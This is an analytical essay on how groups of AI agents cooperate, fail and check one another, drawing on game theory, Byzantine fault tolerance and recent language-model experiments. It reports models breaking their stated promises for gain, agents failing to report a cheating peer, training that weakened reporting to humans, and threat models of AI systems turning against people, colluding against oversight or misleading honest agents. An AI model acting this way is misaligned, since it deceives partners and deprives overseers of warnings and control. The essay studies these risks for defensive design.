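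In *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, Bergstrom (2012) considers a version of the volunteer's dilemma in which several players may offer to help but only one of them has to do the work. The chance that nobody offers still rises with the size of the group, so duplicated effort is not the cause.

An operator can avoid the problem by assigning the job to one agent. If that agent does it 99% of the time, the platform fails 1% of the time, compared with 7.7% when ten agents each decide independently whether to do it at a cost ratio of 0.1. The assigned agent also has no reason to skip the job, since it can't rely on another agent to step in.

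### Experiments with people

Psychologists were studying the problem before Diekmann gave it a mathematical form. Reports that almost 40 neighbours had watched the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese without calling the police prompted a line of research, although there turned out to be no evidence for so many inactive witnesses (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018, *Yes, I'll do it*). In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, someone pretended to have a seizure. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) reports that participants helped 85% of the time when they were alone with the victim. They helped less often with one other bystander present, and less often still with four.

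The experiment measured how often an individual helps, not how often a victim gets help. Kopányi-Peuker points out that each group contained only one real participant; the others were assistants. If five bystanders decided independently and each helped only 32% of the time, the victim would get help as often as from a single bystander who helps 85% of the time.

The usual explanation for the bystander effect is *diffusion of responsibility*, meaning that each bystander feels less responsible when others could act. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) objects that bystanders sometimes say afterwards that they had not expected anyone else to step in. People also hold back around others when nobody needs help, for example when they are free to take a coupon from a limited supply. The paper's model instead relies on fear of public embarrassment. AI agents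 may have no similar fear. If so, the human bystander effect is a poor guide to their behavior, even though they still have an incentive to wait for others.

Kopányi-Peuker tested the incentive on its own. In her experiment, 648 people each made a single decision in a group of known size. A volunteer secured €10 for everyone in the group and paid either €5 or €8. The equilibrium columns below follow from the formula:

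| Group size | Volunteered at €5 | Equilibrium | Volunteered at €8 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 29% | 20% | 11% |
| 15 | 20% | 5% | 11% | 2% |
| 39 | 23% | 1.8% | 23% | 0.6% |
| about 100 | 21% | 0.7% | 18% | 0.2% |

In the group of 39 at €5, for instance, 23% volunteered, whereas the formula gives 1.8%. Only 67% of the three-person groups had a volunteer at €5 and 41% at €8, but all sixteen larger groups had at least one. The larger groups also had redundant volunteers. In the largest, about 22 of the 103 people gave up €5 each when one would have been enough. The group's members still earned about €8.90 on average, against €5 in the equilibrium. The two largest sizes had only one group each at each cost, so the individual choices are better evidence than the group results.

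Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, also found that people volunteered less in larger groups, as the equilibrium predicts. But the share of groups with no volunteer fell, which contradicts the equilibrium. They explain this by adding randomness to people's choices. In a group of 100 with a cost ratio of 0.1, each player should volunteer about 2% of the time. If random variation raises that to 5%, the chance that nobody volunteers drops from about 10% to 0.6%. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, offers another explanation, that some people dislike unknown odds. In her model, larger groups contain some people who always volunteer and others who never do, and help becomes certain.

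Differences in how people behave thus protect large groups from the theory's worst prediction. Erratic choices ruin a weakest-link game, but in a best-shot game one unexpectedly helpful player makes up for everyone else. Copies of one model may lack this protection if they receive the same prompt and nearly always give the same answer.

### Language models that have promised to help

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included a volunteer's dilemma in a test of nine language models. A volunteer receives 0, and a player who holds back receives 1 if someone else volunteers and −5 if nobody does. The researchers assigned each player a public announcement, showed the model all the announcements, and let it choose privately. In groups of 3 to 10, the models went against their announcements in 35% to 41% of situations, with no trend by group size.

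These rates include cases where a model announced it would hold back and then volunteered, so they don't measure refusals to help. A player who believed the announcements and wanted the highest payoff would volunteer only if nobody else had promised to, which would mean breaking its own word in exactly half of the situations. GPT-5-mini's rate was 50% at every group size, and in groups of three to five all its broken promises were profitable. Qwen3-235B never broke its word in groups of three, even when nobody had promised to volunteer and every player would lose 5 if it kept its word.

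GPT-5-mini's way of responding is sensible for one agent but dangerous for a group of copies. If all ten agents promise to volunteer and each believes the other nine, all ten drop out. Nobody volunteers whenever two or more agents promise, because those who promised withdraw and the rest never meant to help. Only a single promise produces exactly one volunteer. This differs from a stag hunt, where more promises make cooperation safer. Shi and colleagues tested one model at a time against fixed announcements, so these group outcomes are inferred from GPT-5-mini's answers, not observed.

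### Raising an alarm

Reporting a misbehaving agent is a natural best-shot task, since one report may be enough to alert people. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), AI agents worked in teams with a peer that cheated. About 30% of the agents mentioned the cheating in their final reports. The rate was 31% among those told to expect an auditor and 29% among the others, a difference too small to show a clear effect.

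The models behind this average differed widely. Claude Opus reported the peer 90% of the time without the warning and 97% with it, and Claude Sonnet did so 87% of the time in both conditions. The other models did so at most 20% of the time, and some never did. Ten agents that each report independently with probability 0.3 would raise at least one alarm 97% of the time, but ten copies of a model that never reports would raise none. Ten independent agents that each report 20% of the time would be about as reliable as a single agent that reports 90% of the time. An operator may therefore get a more reliable alarm by choosing one good reporter than by adding many poor ones.

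An agent that refuses to do harm may still fail to report it. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as an organisation, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists that all shared one set of weights and one collective reward. In tests of the trained model, no agent took control from humans or joined a cyberattack, and at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. But during training, reporting to humans declined persistently in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios. In the third scenario, which tested whistleblowing, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting fell because training never rewarded reports to outsiders, though their experiments do not isolate the cause.

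### Several systems against one

An alarm helps only if someone can act on it. If the deviating system can resist a shutdown, a single well-behaved system may be too weak to stop it, and several may have to combine. Spare systems then provide a different kind of redundancy from spare alarms, because they help by adding to the group's combined strength.

The essay *“Redundant” AI alignment* models this case with many highly capable AI systems that each look after a different person, so that if one gets out of control, the others can rein it in. Each of the n systems has a capability X, drawn independently from the same distribution. A system with capability x turns against people with probability p(x), and the others stop it if their combined capability C exceeds x. The essay gives four ways of calculating C.

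If the systems cannot cooperate, C is the capability of the best single opponent. Only the most capable system can then escape, and it does so whenever it turns. If the chance p that a system turns is 5% at every level of capability, the chance of catastrophe is 5% whether there are two systems or two hundred. If more capable systems are more likely to turn, adding systems raises the chance of catastrophe, because the most capable of two hundred is likely to be more capable than the most capable of two.

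If the other systems cooperate perfectly, C is the sum of their capabilities, so the most capable system escapes only if its own capability exceeds C. If each system's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, the chance of this is 1/(n − 1)!, which is one half for three systems and about 1 in 363,000 for ten. The chance of catastrophe is even smaller, because the most capable system must also misbehave.

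Between these extremes, systems that work together lose some of their combined capability. For a team of M systems, the essay multiplies the sum of their capabilities by M^(−d), where d measures how badly they cooperate, and it assumes that the systems form the most capable team they can. Cooperation is perfect at d = 0, and at d = 1 or above, no team is more capable than its strongest member. The essay then multiplies the result by a factor a, which is below one if escaping is easier than catching an escapee. In that case, systems other than the most capable may also get away.

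Nine opponents that each have a capability of 1 show how much these assumptions matter:

| How the nine opponents combine | They can stop a system with capability below |
|---|---|
| Best single opponent | 1 |
| Perfect cooperation | 9 |
| Cooperation with a cost, d = 0.5 | 3 |
| The same cost, with an attacker's advantage of a = 0.37 | 1.1 |

In the last row, nine systems together can barely stop one that is as capable as each of them.

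### Ten systems and two hundred

The essay's simulations of the model use a range of values for each unknown. The chance of turning averages 5%, d is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a has a median of 0.37. The simulations assume that improvements multiply a system's capability, so a few systems end up far ahead of the rest. In the narrow case, the logarithm of capability has a variance of 1, and a system one standard deviation above the median is 2.7 times as capable as the median system. In the wide case, which represents a later stage, the variance is 10 and such a system is about 24 times as capable as the median.

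| Spread of capability | 10 systems | 200 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 95% confidence that the chance of catastrophe is at most 15% | High confidence that it is at most 1% |
| Wide | | A chance above 10% remains quite likely |

Under the same assumptions about the chance of turning, the 95% upper bound is about 15% both for ten systems and for one system with nobody to stop it. By this measure, ten systems provide no more protection than one, though they may lower the risk in more typical cases. With ten systems, there are ten chances for one to turn, and where the attacker has an advantage, several of them may be able to escape. A wide spread in strength also weakens a group of two hundred, because the strongest system can outweigh most of the others put together.

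The inputs are guesses by the author, who invites readers to substitute their own. The essay concludes that redundancy would be useful in the early stages of superhuman AI but that its value would fall, perhaps quickly, as capabilities diverge. It also makes the large assumption that systems fail independently, when systems with a shared fault could all misbehave at the same time. And it sets aside the possibility that misbehaving systems cooperate, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

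The model also leaves out incentives by assuming that every other system helps fight a deviant as soon as one deviates. If defenders lose something by fighting and a few of them would be enough, each has a reason to leave the work to the others, and the two hundred defenders face a threshold game of their own.

### Whether the systems would check one another

Some AI safety researchers expect highly capable systems to cooperate with one another against people, which would be worse than free riding. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that operators can make such collusion difficult. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely and deal with each other repeatedly, especially if some of them can succeed without the rest. Drexler proposed instead that some systems suggest answers to a question while many others, with different training and goals, look for faults.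 The systems would communicate only through limited channels and make each decision once, without a history of earlier dealings.

Any one honest critic could expose a deceptive answer, so it goes unexposed only if every critic stays silent. If each critic independently stays silent with probability 0.9, this happens about 35% of the time with ten critics and about 0.5% of the time with fifty.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, replied by describing twenty systems far more intelligent than people. If all twenty do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he thinks it is hubris to expect that people can get them to choose betrayal. Each could, for instance, simulate the others and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. Their decisions would then not be independent. If the critics either all stay silent or all speak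 up, a deception with a 90% chance of getting past one critic has the same chance of getting past fifty.

The disagreement is therefore more about whether a larger number of systems makes coordination harder than about how many must coordinate. Drexler's argument depends on some systems' choices remaining separate, while Yudkowsky's depends on sufficiently intelligent systems being able to link their choices despite different training and limited communication. Drexler claimed only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one that fails does not refute him. But an operator needs to know which arrangements work, and his argument includes no tests of them on the kind of system Yudkowsky describes.

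Yudkowsky accepted that people might keep weaker systems from cooperating, but he asked what those systems could do to prevent disaster when stronger ones arrived some months later. Drexler answered that people could use the weaker systems to plan and build defences first. Yudkowsky also thought it safer to build one system that works on a narrow engineering problem and never thinks about other minds, because systems that watch each other for deception have to reason about deception.

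One critic of Drexler's proposal argued that copies of a model may have no reason to betray each other, and that nobody knows how to prevent this. Drexler agreed that people should treat several copies as a single source of information for some purposes, and pointed out that his proposal relies on systems that differ.

Another objection, drawn from politics, was that authoritarian leaders keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily find enough allies for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder. Both can be right, because a larger group makes it easier to find enough participants but also more likely that someone reports the plot. Suppose each system joins a plot independently with probability 0.1 and three are enough to carry it out. Doubling the group from ten to twenty raises the chance of finding at least three from 7%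 to 32%. If the plot instead fails when a single system reports it, and each stays silent with probability 0.9, doubling the group lowers the chance that it stays secret from 35% to 12%.

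## How many arbitrary deviations a group can survive

A free rider or a plotter has a goal, so an operator can try to predict what it will do. Other deviations are harder to predict. An agent may crash, misread a file, or tell one colleague that an update is safe and another that it is not. Computer scientists call a member that may behave in any way *Byzantine*. A group that can survive a given number of Byzantine members can survive deviations of any kind by that many members.

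### One liar among three

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city who communicate by messenger and must agree on a plan, even though some of them may be traitors. In the core problem, one commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

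Suppose agent A on the ten-agent platform tells B and C whether to install an update, and one of the three may be lying. B hears "install" from A, but C reports that A said "hold". Either C is lying about A's message or A sent two different messages, and B can't tell which. If C is the liar, B must follow A's honest instruction and install, so B must install whenever it receives these two messages. By the same reasoning, C must hold if A tells it to hold, whatever B reports. So when A is the liar, B installs and C holds, and the two honest agents fail to agree.

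More rounds of messages don't help, because a liar can keep its story consistent. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments about this kind of problem often go wrong, and they cite their earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), for the rigorous proof. Lamport later recalled that people had generally assumed three processors could tolerate one faulty one. Two honest votes outvote one false vote if everyone sees the same three votes, but a liar can show each member a different vote.

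### Why unsigned messages need 3f + 1 members

A fourth agent, D, solves the problem. A sends its order to B, C and D, each of them passes on what it heard to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three values it now has. If D is the liar, B gets the correct order from both A and C, so D's report can't change the majority. If A is the liar, the other three pass on its messages accurately, so they all end up with the same three values and reach the same decision, using a fixed default if there is no majority.

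In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f liars. If six agents could tolerate two liars, then three agents could tolerate one by each simulating two of the six, since a single liar would control only two of the simulated agents. The earlier argument showed that three agents cannot tolerate one liar, so six cannot tolerate two. Lamport and colleagues show that approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another, needs just as many members.

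Ten agents can therefore tolerate three liars, but their method requires agents to relay messages again at every level. One order takes 9 messages among four agents with one possible liar and 3,609 among ten agents with three. Later methods need fewer messages, although *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting* (2021) notes that tolerating f liars takes at least f + 1 rounds of messages even under favourable conditions. This limit applies to methods that don't use randomness.

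### What signatures change

Signatures limit what a liar can do. If nobody can forge or alter an honest agent's signed message, C cannot pretend that A said "hold". If A signs both "install" and "hold", B and C can show each other the two orders, see that A is lying, and apply the same default. Three agents are then enough to cope with one liar, and Lamport and colleagues prove that signed orders work with any number of liars.

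The requirement is stricter when every member starts with its own view and the group must adopt any view that all honest members share. *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017) states that the group can then tolerate deviation by fewer than half of its members, even with signatures. A signature proves who made a claim but not that the claim is true. If five honest agents report that an update is unsafe and five liars report that it is safe, nobody can tell which five to believe. Ten agents can therefore tolerate four liars with signatures and three without.

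All these methods protect the group's decision, but they don't control what members do afterwards. Three dishonest agents cannot stop seven honest ones from agreeing to reject a bad update, yet any one of the three can still install it on the part of the platform it controls. If an intruder can then spread from that part to the rest, the agreement has not protected the platform.

### Resilience and immunity

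*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) combines this concern about arbitrary behaviour with an analysis of incentives. An equilibrium is *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to k players can make any of its members better off by deviating. It is *t-immune* if up to t players can do anything at all without making the players who keep to it worse off. It is *(k, t)-robust* if it withstands both kinds of deviation together. A Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient but may not be even 1-immune.

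Under this strict definition of resilience, a deviation counts against an equilibrium even if only one member of the coalition gains and the others lose, because that member might have hijacked the others' machines or paid them to help. Immunity covers players whose goals the designer doesn't know. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, for example, almost 70% of users shared nothing, while the top 1% of hosts supplied nearly half of the responses. Sharing used bandwidth and carried a risk of lawsuits, so a designer who assumed ordinary self-interest would not have predicted that those hosts would share so much.

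An equilibrium can give no coalition a reason to deviate and still leave the group vulnerable to a single deviation. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives the example of a group of negotiators who each receive 2 if everybody stays at the table. If anyone leaves, those who leave receive 1 and those who stay receive 0. No coalition of any size gains by leaving, but a single departure reduces every remaining negotiator's payoff from 2 to 0.

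### Sharing a key among ten agents

Secret sharing shows where the numerical limits come from. Suppose an operator splits the key to the platform's master controls into ten shares and gives one to each of ten agents. Any m shares recover the key, and fewer than m reveal nothing about it. If d agents deviate, m must be larger than d, or those agents could recover the key by pooling their shares.

The deviating agents may also hand in false shares. In the standard scheme, each share is a point on a curve that any m points determine, and two different curves have at most m − 1 points in common. The true curve fits the 10 − d honest shares, while a false curve fits at most the d false shares and m − 1 honest ones. The honest agents can identify the true curve if 10 − d is greater than d + m − 1, so m can be at most 10 − 2d. With three deviating agents, m = 4 is the only value that meets both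 conditions. With four, no value works, because m would have to be at least 5 and at most 2. The scheme therefore again tolerates deviation by fewer than a third of the group.

Incentives alone can deter much larger coalitions. Suppose recovering a key takes all ten shares, and an agent is tempted to collect the other nine and withhold its own. Abraham and colleagues have the agents exchange shares repeatedly. Each round uses the real key with probability α and is otherwise a dummy, and agents learn which it was only after the exchange. If an agent withholds its share in a dummy round, the process ends and nobody gets the key. If the key is worth 1 to an agent when everyone gets it, 4 when only that agent gets it, and nothing when nobody does, withholding is worth at most 4α, so an agent gains nothing by it if α is at most one quarter.

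Allowing for a small chance that the cryptography fails, this arrangement is resilient to coalitions of up to nine agents. But it has no immunity, because if one agent crashes, the other nine never recover the key.

### What conversation can replace

A trusted third party, or *mediator*, makes many of these problems easy. The generals could send their orders through someone who passes the same message to everyone. The main possibility result is that if a (k, t)-robust equilibrium exists with a mediator, players can reproduce it by exchanging private messages whenever n > 3k + 3t, even if they don't know one another's payoffs. When k is zero, the condition becomes n > 3t, which is the generals' limit.

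Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, prove that smaller groups cannot always do this and work out which additional tools help. For ten agents, their conditions give:

| What the agents have | Condition | Arbitrary members tolerated if k = 1 | If k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages | n > 3k + 3t | 2 | 0 |
| Known payoffs and a joint punishment | n > 2k + 3t | 2 | 1 |
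| Messages that everyone receives identically | n > 2k + 2t | 3 | 1 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 2 | 2 |
| Cryptography and a trusted register of signatures | n > k + t | 8 | 6 |

The last three rows allow a small error, so a player might still gain slightly by deviating. A joint punishment is a response that leaves every player worse off than in the equilibrium, even if k + t players refuse to take part.

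The result lets a group do without a mediator, but it does not make a fragile game robust. Halpern points out that equilibria more robust than Nash equilibrium do not always exist. If one agent's missed check lets an intruder into the whole platform, the agents cannot fix that weakness by communicating.

### The earlier games under both tests

Suppose all ten agents choose effort 10 in the weakest-link game, with the same payoffs as before (twice the lowest effort, minus the agent's own). If a coalition lowers its effort to e, the minimum falls to e and its members receive at most e instead of 10, so no coalition gains, even one that includes all ten agents. But if one agent chooses zero, for whatever reason, the payoff of each of the other nine falls from 10 to −10.

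Zero effort does much better on immunity, which measures losses relative to the equilibrium. If all ten agents choose zero, they have nothing to lose, so nobody can harm an agent that stays there. Only a coalition of all ten could gain by moving.

A group that exactly meets its threshold is less resilient. If eight of the ten agents must check their updates and exactly eight do, a checking agent can trade places with one that is skipping. The platform still works, and the first agent saves the effort of a check. The same swap is possible when one volunteer serves the whole group. Neither equilibrium is immune, because the remaining agents lose the benefit if one of the eight, or the lone volunteer, stops. Deviations by agents that were already holding back do no harm, so the volunteer's game depends on one particular agent, although any agent could have filled the role.

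Applying the definitions to ten agents gives these results:

| What the agents do | Largest coalition size with nothing to gain | Arbitrary members that leave the rest unharmed |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, all at full effort | 10 | 0 |
| Weakest link, all at zero | 9 | 9 |
| Eight needed, exactly eight contribute | 1 | 0 |
| One needed, exactly one volunteers | 1 | 0 |
| Eight needed, all ten contribute | 0 | 2 |
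| The same, with a fine above the cost of contributing | 10 | 2 |

The zeros in the last column have the same cause in the threshold and volunteer games. If contributing is a burden, a self-interested agent contributes in equilibrium only when it is pivotal, meaning that everyone would lose the benefit without its contribution, at least if no agent randomises. An efficient equilibrium of this kind therefore has no spare contributors, so it cannot be immune to even one failure.

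Spare capacity may still be well worth having. If eight agents check and each fails independently 1% of the time, the platform fails 7.7% of the time. If all ten check, it fails about 0.01% of the time. When each agent values a working platform at v, this reduction is worth about 0.77v to the group, so the two extra checks are worthwhile if each costs less than 0.39v. But an agent that expects the other nine to check this reliably gains from its own check only if the cost is below 0.0033v. For any cost between those two figures, the group benefits from extra checks that no member has reason to supply, so someone has to pay for them or require them.

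In a weakest-link game, extra effort by some agents cannot make up for another's deviation, so the operator has to change the rule that determines the joint outcome, for instance by having a second agent check each update. Each pair of checkers then plays a best-shot game, in which either can rely on the other's effort, so the operator also needs a fee or a fine to keep both checking.

### Language-model groups with a faulty member

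Jo and Park (2025) observe in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* that existing frameworks for groups of language models generally treat errors as unintentional and ignore hostile members. Several experiments now test how a faulty or hostile member affects the group.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared three group structures in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat group, agents talk to one another as equals. In a hierarchical group, one agent oversees others that also exchange work. The groups had two to five members running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. The researchers made one member faulty by rewriting its instructions or inserting errors into its messages. On a 100-point scale, performance fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical groups, 10.5 in flat groups and 23.7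 in chains.

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to an overseer that sees several answers to the same subtask. If they are right, the benefit comes from duplicated work, which hierarchies don't always include and other structures could add. The comparison may also favour hierarchies because the chain and flat categories each include a system tested only on writing code, where faults did the most damage (22.6 points, against 4.7 in translation). The paper's conclusion gives drops of both 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical groups, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the differences.

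The faulty agent's position also mattered. In a software team arranged as a chain, a faulty product manager lowered the score on coding problems to 22.0, compared with 26.8 for a faulty engineer. So an overseer can protect a group from other members' faults while leaving it more exposed to the overseer's own.

In a three-agent coding chain, one faulty coder reduced accuracy from 76% to 43%. Telling the agents to challenge one another's work and adding an inspector that corrected every message raised it back to 75%. The inspector was always honest, so the experiment did not test how the group would perform with a faulty one.

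Reaching agreement can be hard even without a faulty member. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested groups of 4, 8 or 16 copies of a small Qwen3 model. Each copy started with a different number, and the group had 50 rounds to settle on one of those numbers. With only honest agents, 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the 8-billion-parameter model in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Merely mentioning that hostile agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

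These honest groups would have succeeded every time if the models had followed a fixed rule, such as adopting the smallest number announced in the first round. The failures therefore come from how the models tried to coordinate.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest copies of the larger model. Even one sharply reduced success. The honest agents rarely settled on an improper number and usually ran out of time instead. Each hostile agent had to send everyone the same message, so it lacked the ability that makes three generals too few to tolerate one traitor, which is sending different messages to different recipients. The prompt may have contributed to the failures, since one passage required all agents to propose the same number and another required only the honest ones to do so. An agent that followed the stricter wording would wait for the hostile agent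 to propose the same number.

Hostile agents can also mislead much stronger models. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had four honest copies of GPT-5.6 Sol exchange answers to competition mathematics problems with three hostile agents, which always claimed complete confidence. Under an existing method that gives more weight to agents that report high confidence, the honest copies' accuracy fell from 100% before the exchange to 10%. Under Lee and colleagues' own method, in which each agent scores the answers it receives and discards the worst, it fell only to 93%.

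With unsigned messages, a group of seven agents can tolerate at most two hostile members, and this group had three. The good result does not contradict that limit, because the honest agents did not have to reach guaranteed agreement and could each check a mathematical answer independently. They would have done even better without communicating, since a simple majority vote on the initial answers would always have been right. Communication did help weaker members in another test, which used problems from a different competition. In one network, a weaker model's accuracy rose from 63% to 78%, while a stronger model's fell from 78% to 68%.

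Performance under the new method did not decline steadily as the number of hostile agents rose from one to three. But Lee and colleagues removed a weak honest agent for each hostile one they added, so the number of unreliable agents stayed at three. The hostile agents also used only one tactic, repeating a weak model's answers with false confidence. This tactic directly targets the older method, and a more persuasive opponent could do more damage.

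### Where the classical guarantees do not apply

The proofs assume that honest members follow the method exactly, whatever a liar tells them. But a language model may adopt a false argument and pass it on, and a bound on the number of liars is not much use if each liar can persuade honest members to do this. When honest copies of GPT-5.6 Sol gave up correct answers, the group in effect had more than three faulty members. Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness in code review, where agents that had noticed a bug accepted the same faulty code once it included a comment claiming the bug had been fixed.

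An operator can avoid part of this problem by running the agreement method in ordinary software and using the models only to supply the initial answers. The software will not be persuaded, and it can also meet the proofs' other requirements, such as reliable delivery and known senders. But combining the answers is still difficult. Lamport and colleagues base majority voting on the assumption that all working processors produce the same output from the same input. Two honest language models may write different reports or programs from the same input, and if all the texts differ, there is no majority.

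A group can also agree on a wrong answer. Lamport and colleagues wanted to prevent a few traitors from forcing a bad plan on the group, but they found it hard to define a bad plan. They reasoned that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and that neither plan could then be called bad. This is reasonable when the generals' opinions are the only standard. But an update with a hidden flaw is bad even if honest agents are evenly divided about it, and one liar can then decide the vote. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by using questions with known correct answers, but they warn that an overconfident agent may still reject good answers from its neighbours and stay wrong.

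The operator has to choose f, the number of arbitrary failures the group should tolerate, in advance. Ten agents can tolerate three arbitrary members, whatever caused them to fail, but if the agents are copies with a shared flaw, more than three may fail at once.

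## When systems fail together

A group of ten agents that uses the right procedure can tolerate up to three of them failing in arbitrary ways. If each agent fails 1% of the time and the failures are unrelated, four or more fail together about once in 500,000 cases. But a flaw in something all ten agents share can disable them all at once, and no method of voting or passing messages helps when that happens. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*.

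### What a shared cause does to spare systems

Suppose any one of five systems is enough to protect a platform, and each fails with probability 0.01. If they fail independently, all five fail together with probability 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. Now suppose that one in ten of each system's failures has a cause that makes all five fail, such as a bug in a model they all run on. That cause occurs with probability 0.001, so the probability of joint failure is about 10⁻³. This is ten million times higher than before, although each system is just as reliable.

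Reliability engineers write β for the share of a system's failures that come from a common cause. With n systems that each fail with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ.

Each added system shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged.

| Systems | Independent failures | A tenth shared | A hundredth shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
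| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |

When a tenth of failures are shared, adding a second system makes joint failure about nine times less likely. A third adds very little protection, and a fourth and fifth add almost none. Reducing the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth makes it ten times less likely that all five fail together, an improvement that no number of extra systems could achieve.

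### Programs written separately

Software engineers once had several teams write the same program separately and took a majority vote of the outputs, hoping the programs would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986. Without communicating, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases. The programs failed on the same cases significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometric calculations, accounted for most of the shared failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with AI.

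People working separately can make the same mistakes because some parts of a task are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee showed in theory why failures in their programs are therefore not independent. Suppose programs fail 1% of the time on average, but only on the hardest tenth of inputs, where each fails 10% of the time. Two programs then fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.001, ten times the figure for independent failures. Five fail together with probability 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻¹⁰. Each extra program still reduces the risk in this case, which it would not do if a single cause made every system fail.

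In the 2026 version, Ron and colleagues used five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed on the same case in 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of these failures came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard.

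Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, a vote of three would have failed on less than one case on average. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, while the other third failed on about 416 cases each, slightly more than the average single program. Whether voting worked therefore depended mainly on which programs were in the group. An operator can tell which groups work only by checking where the programs' failures overlap.

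### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used existing results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On the first leaderboard, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected at random.

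Some of this agreement arises because many models on such leaderboards are variants of one another. But one pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Random choice is also a low baseline, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and people would probably tend to choose it too.

Using models from different companies does not help much. After controlling for other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on only 2 to 7 percentage points more of their shared errors than two models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues,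 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that takes into account how likely a model was to choose each answer. The models that operators would most want as backups may therefore be among the most alike.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests that changing vendors achieves so little because companies train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and evaluate their systems on the same tests. It cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models gave less than half the gain in reliability expected if their failures were independent. The gain depended much more on the choice of models than on the programming language or the prompt.

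Shared errors also limit what operators gain by averaging. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Any two forecasters will be wrong together when an event surprises everyone, so some correlation is unavoidable, but the paper puts the usual figure for people at only 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

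n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and even a thousand would be worth only 1.3. At a correlation of 0.2, a large crowd of people is worth about five.

Averaging the answers of many copies of one model removes only part of its error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this with rough numerical estimates. When copies of a model answered the same question separately, their random variations were almost completely unrelated, so averaging cancelled them out. Averaging did not remove the model's typical error on that question, which different models largely shared. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme questions. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others, which differs from what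 Kim and colleagues found.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single voter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models answer multiple-choice questions. The best scored 90.5%, and a majority vote scored 84.3%. Fifteen models that were each right 70% of the time would reach 95% by voting if their errors were independent. In this study, however, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so a best-shot rule would have worked much better than voting, but only with someone able to recognise a correct answer.

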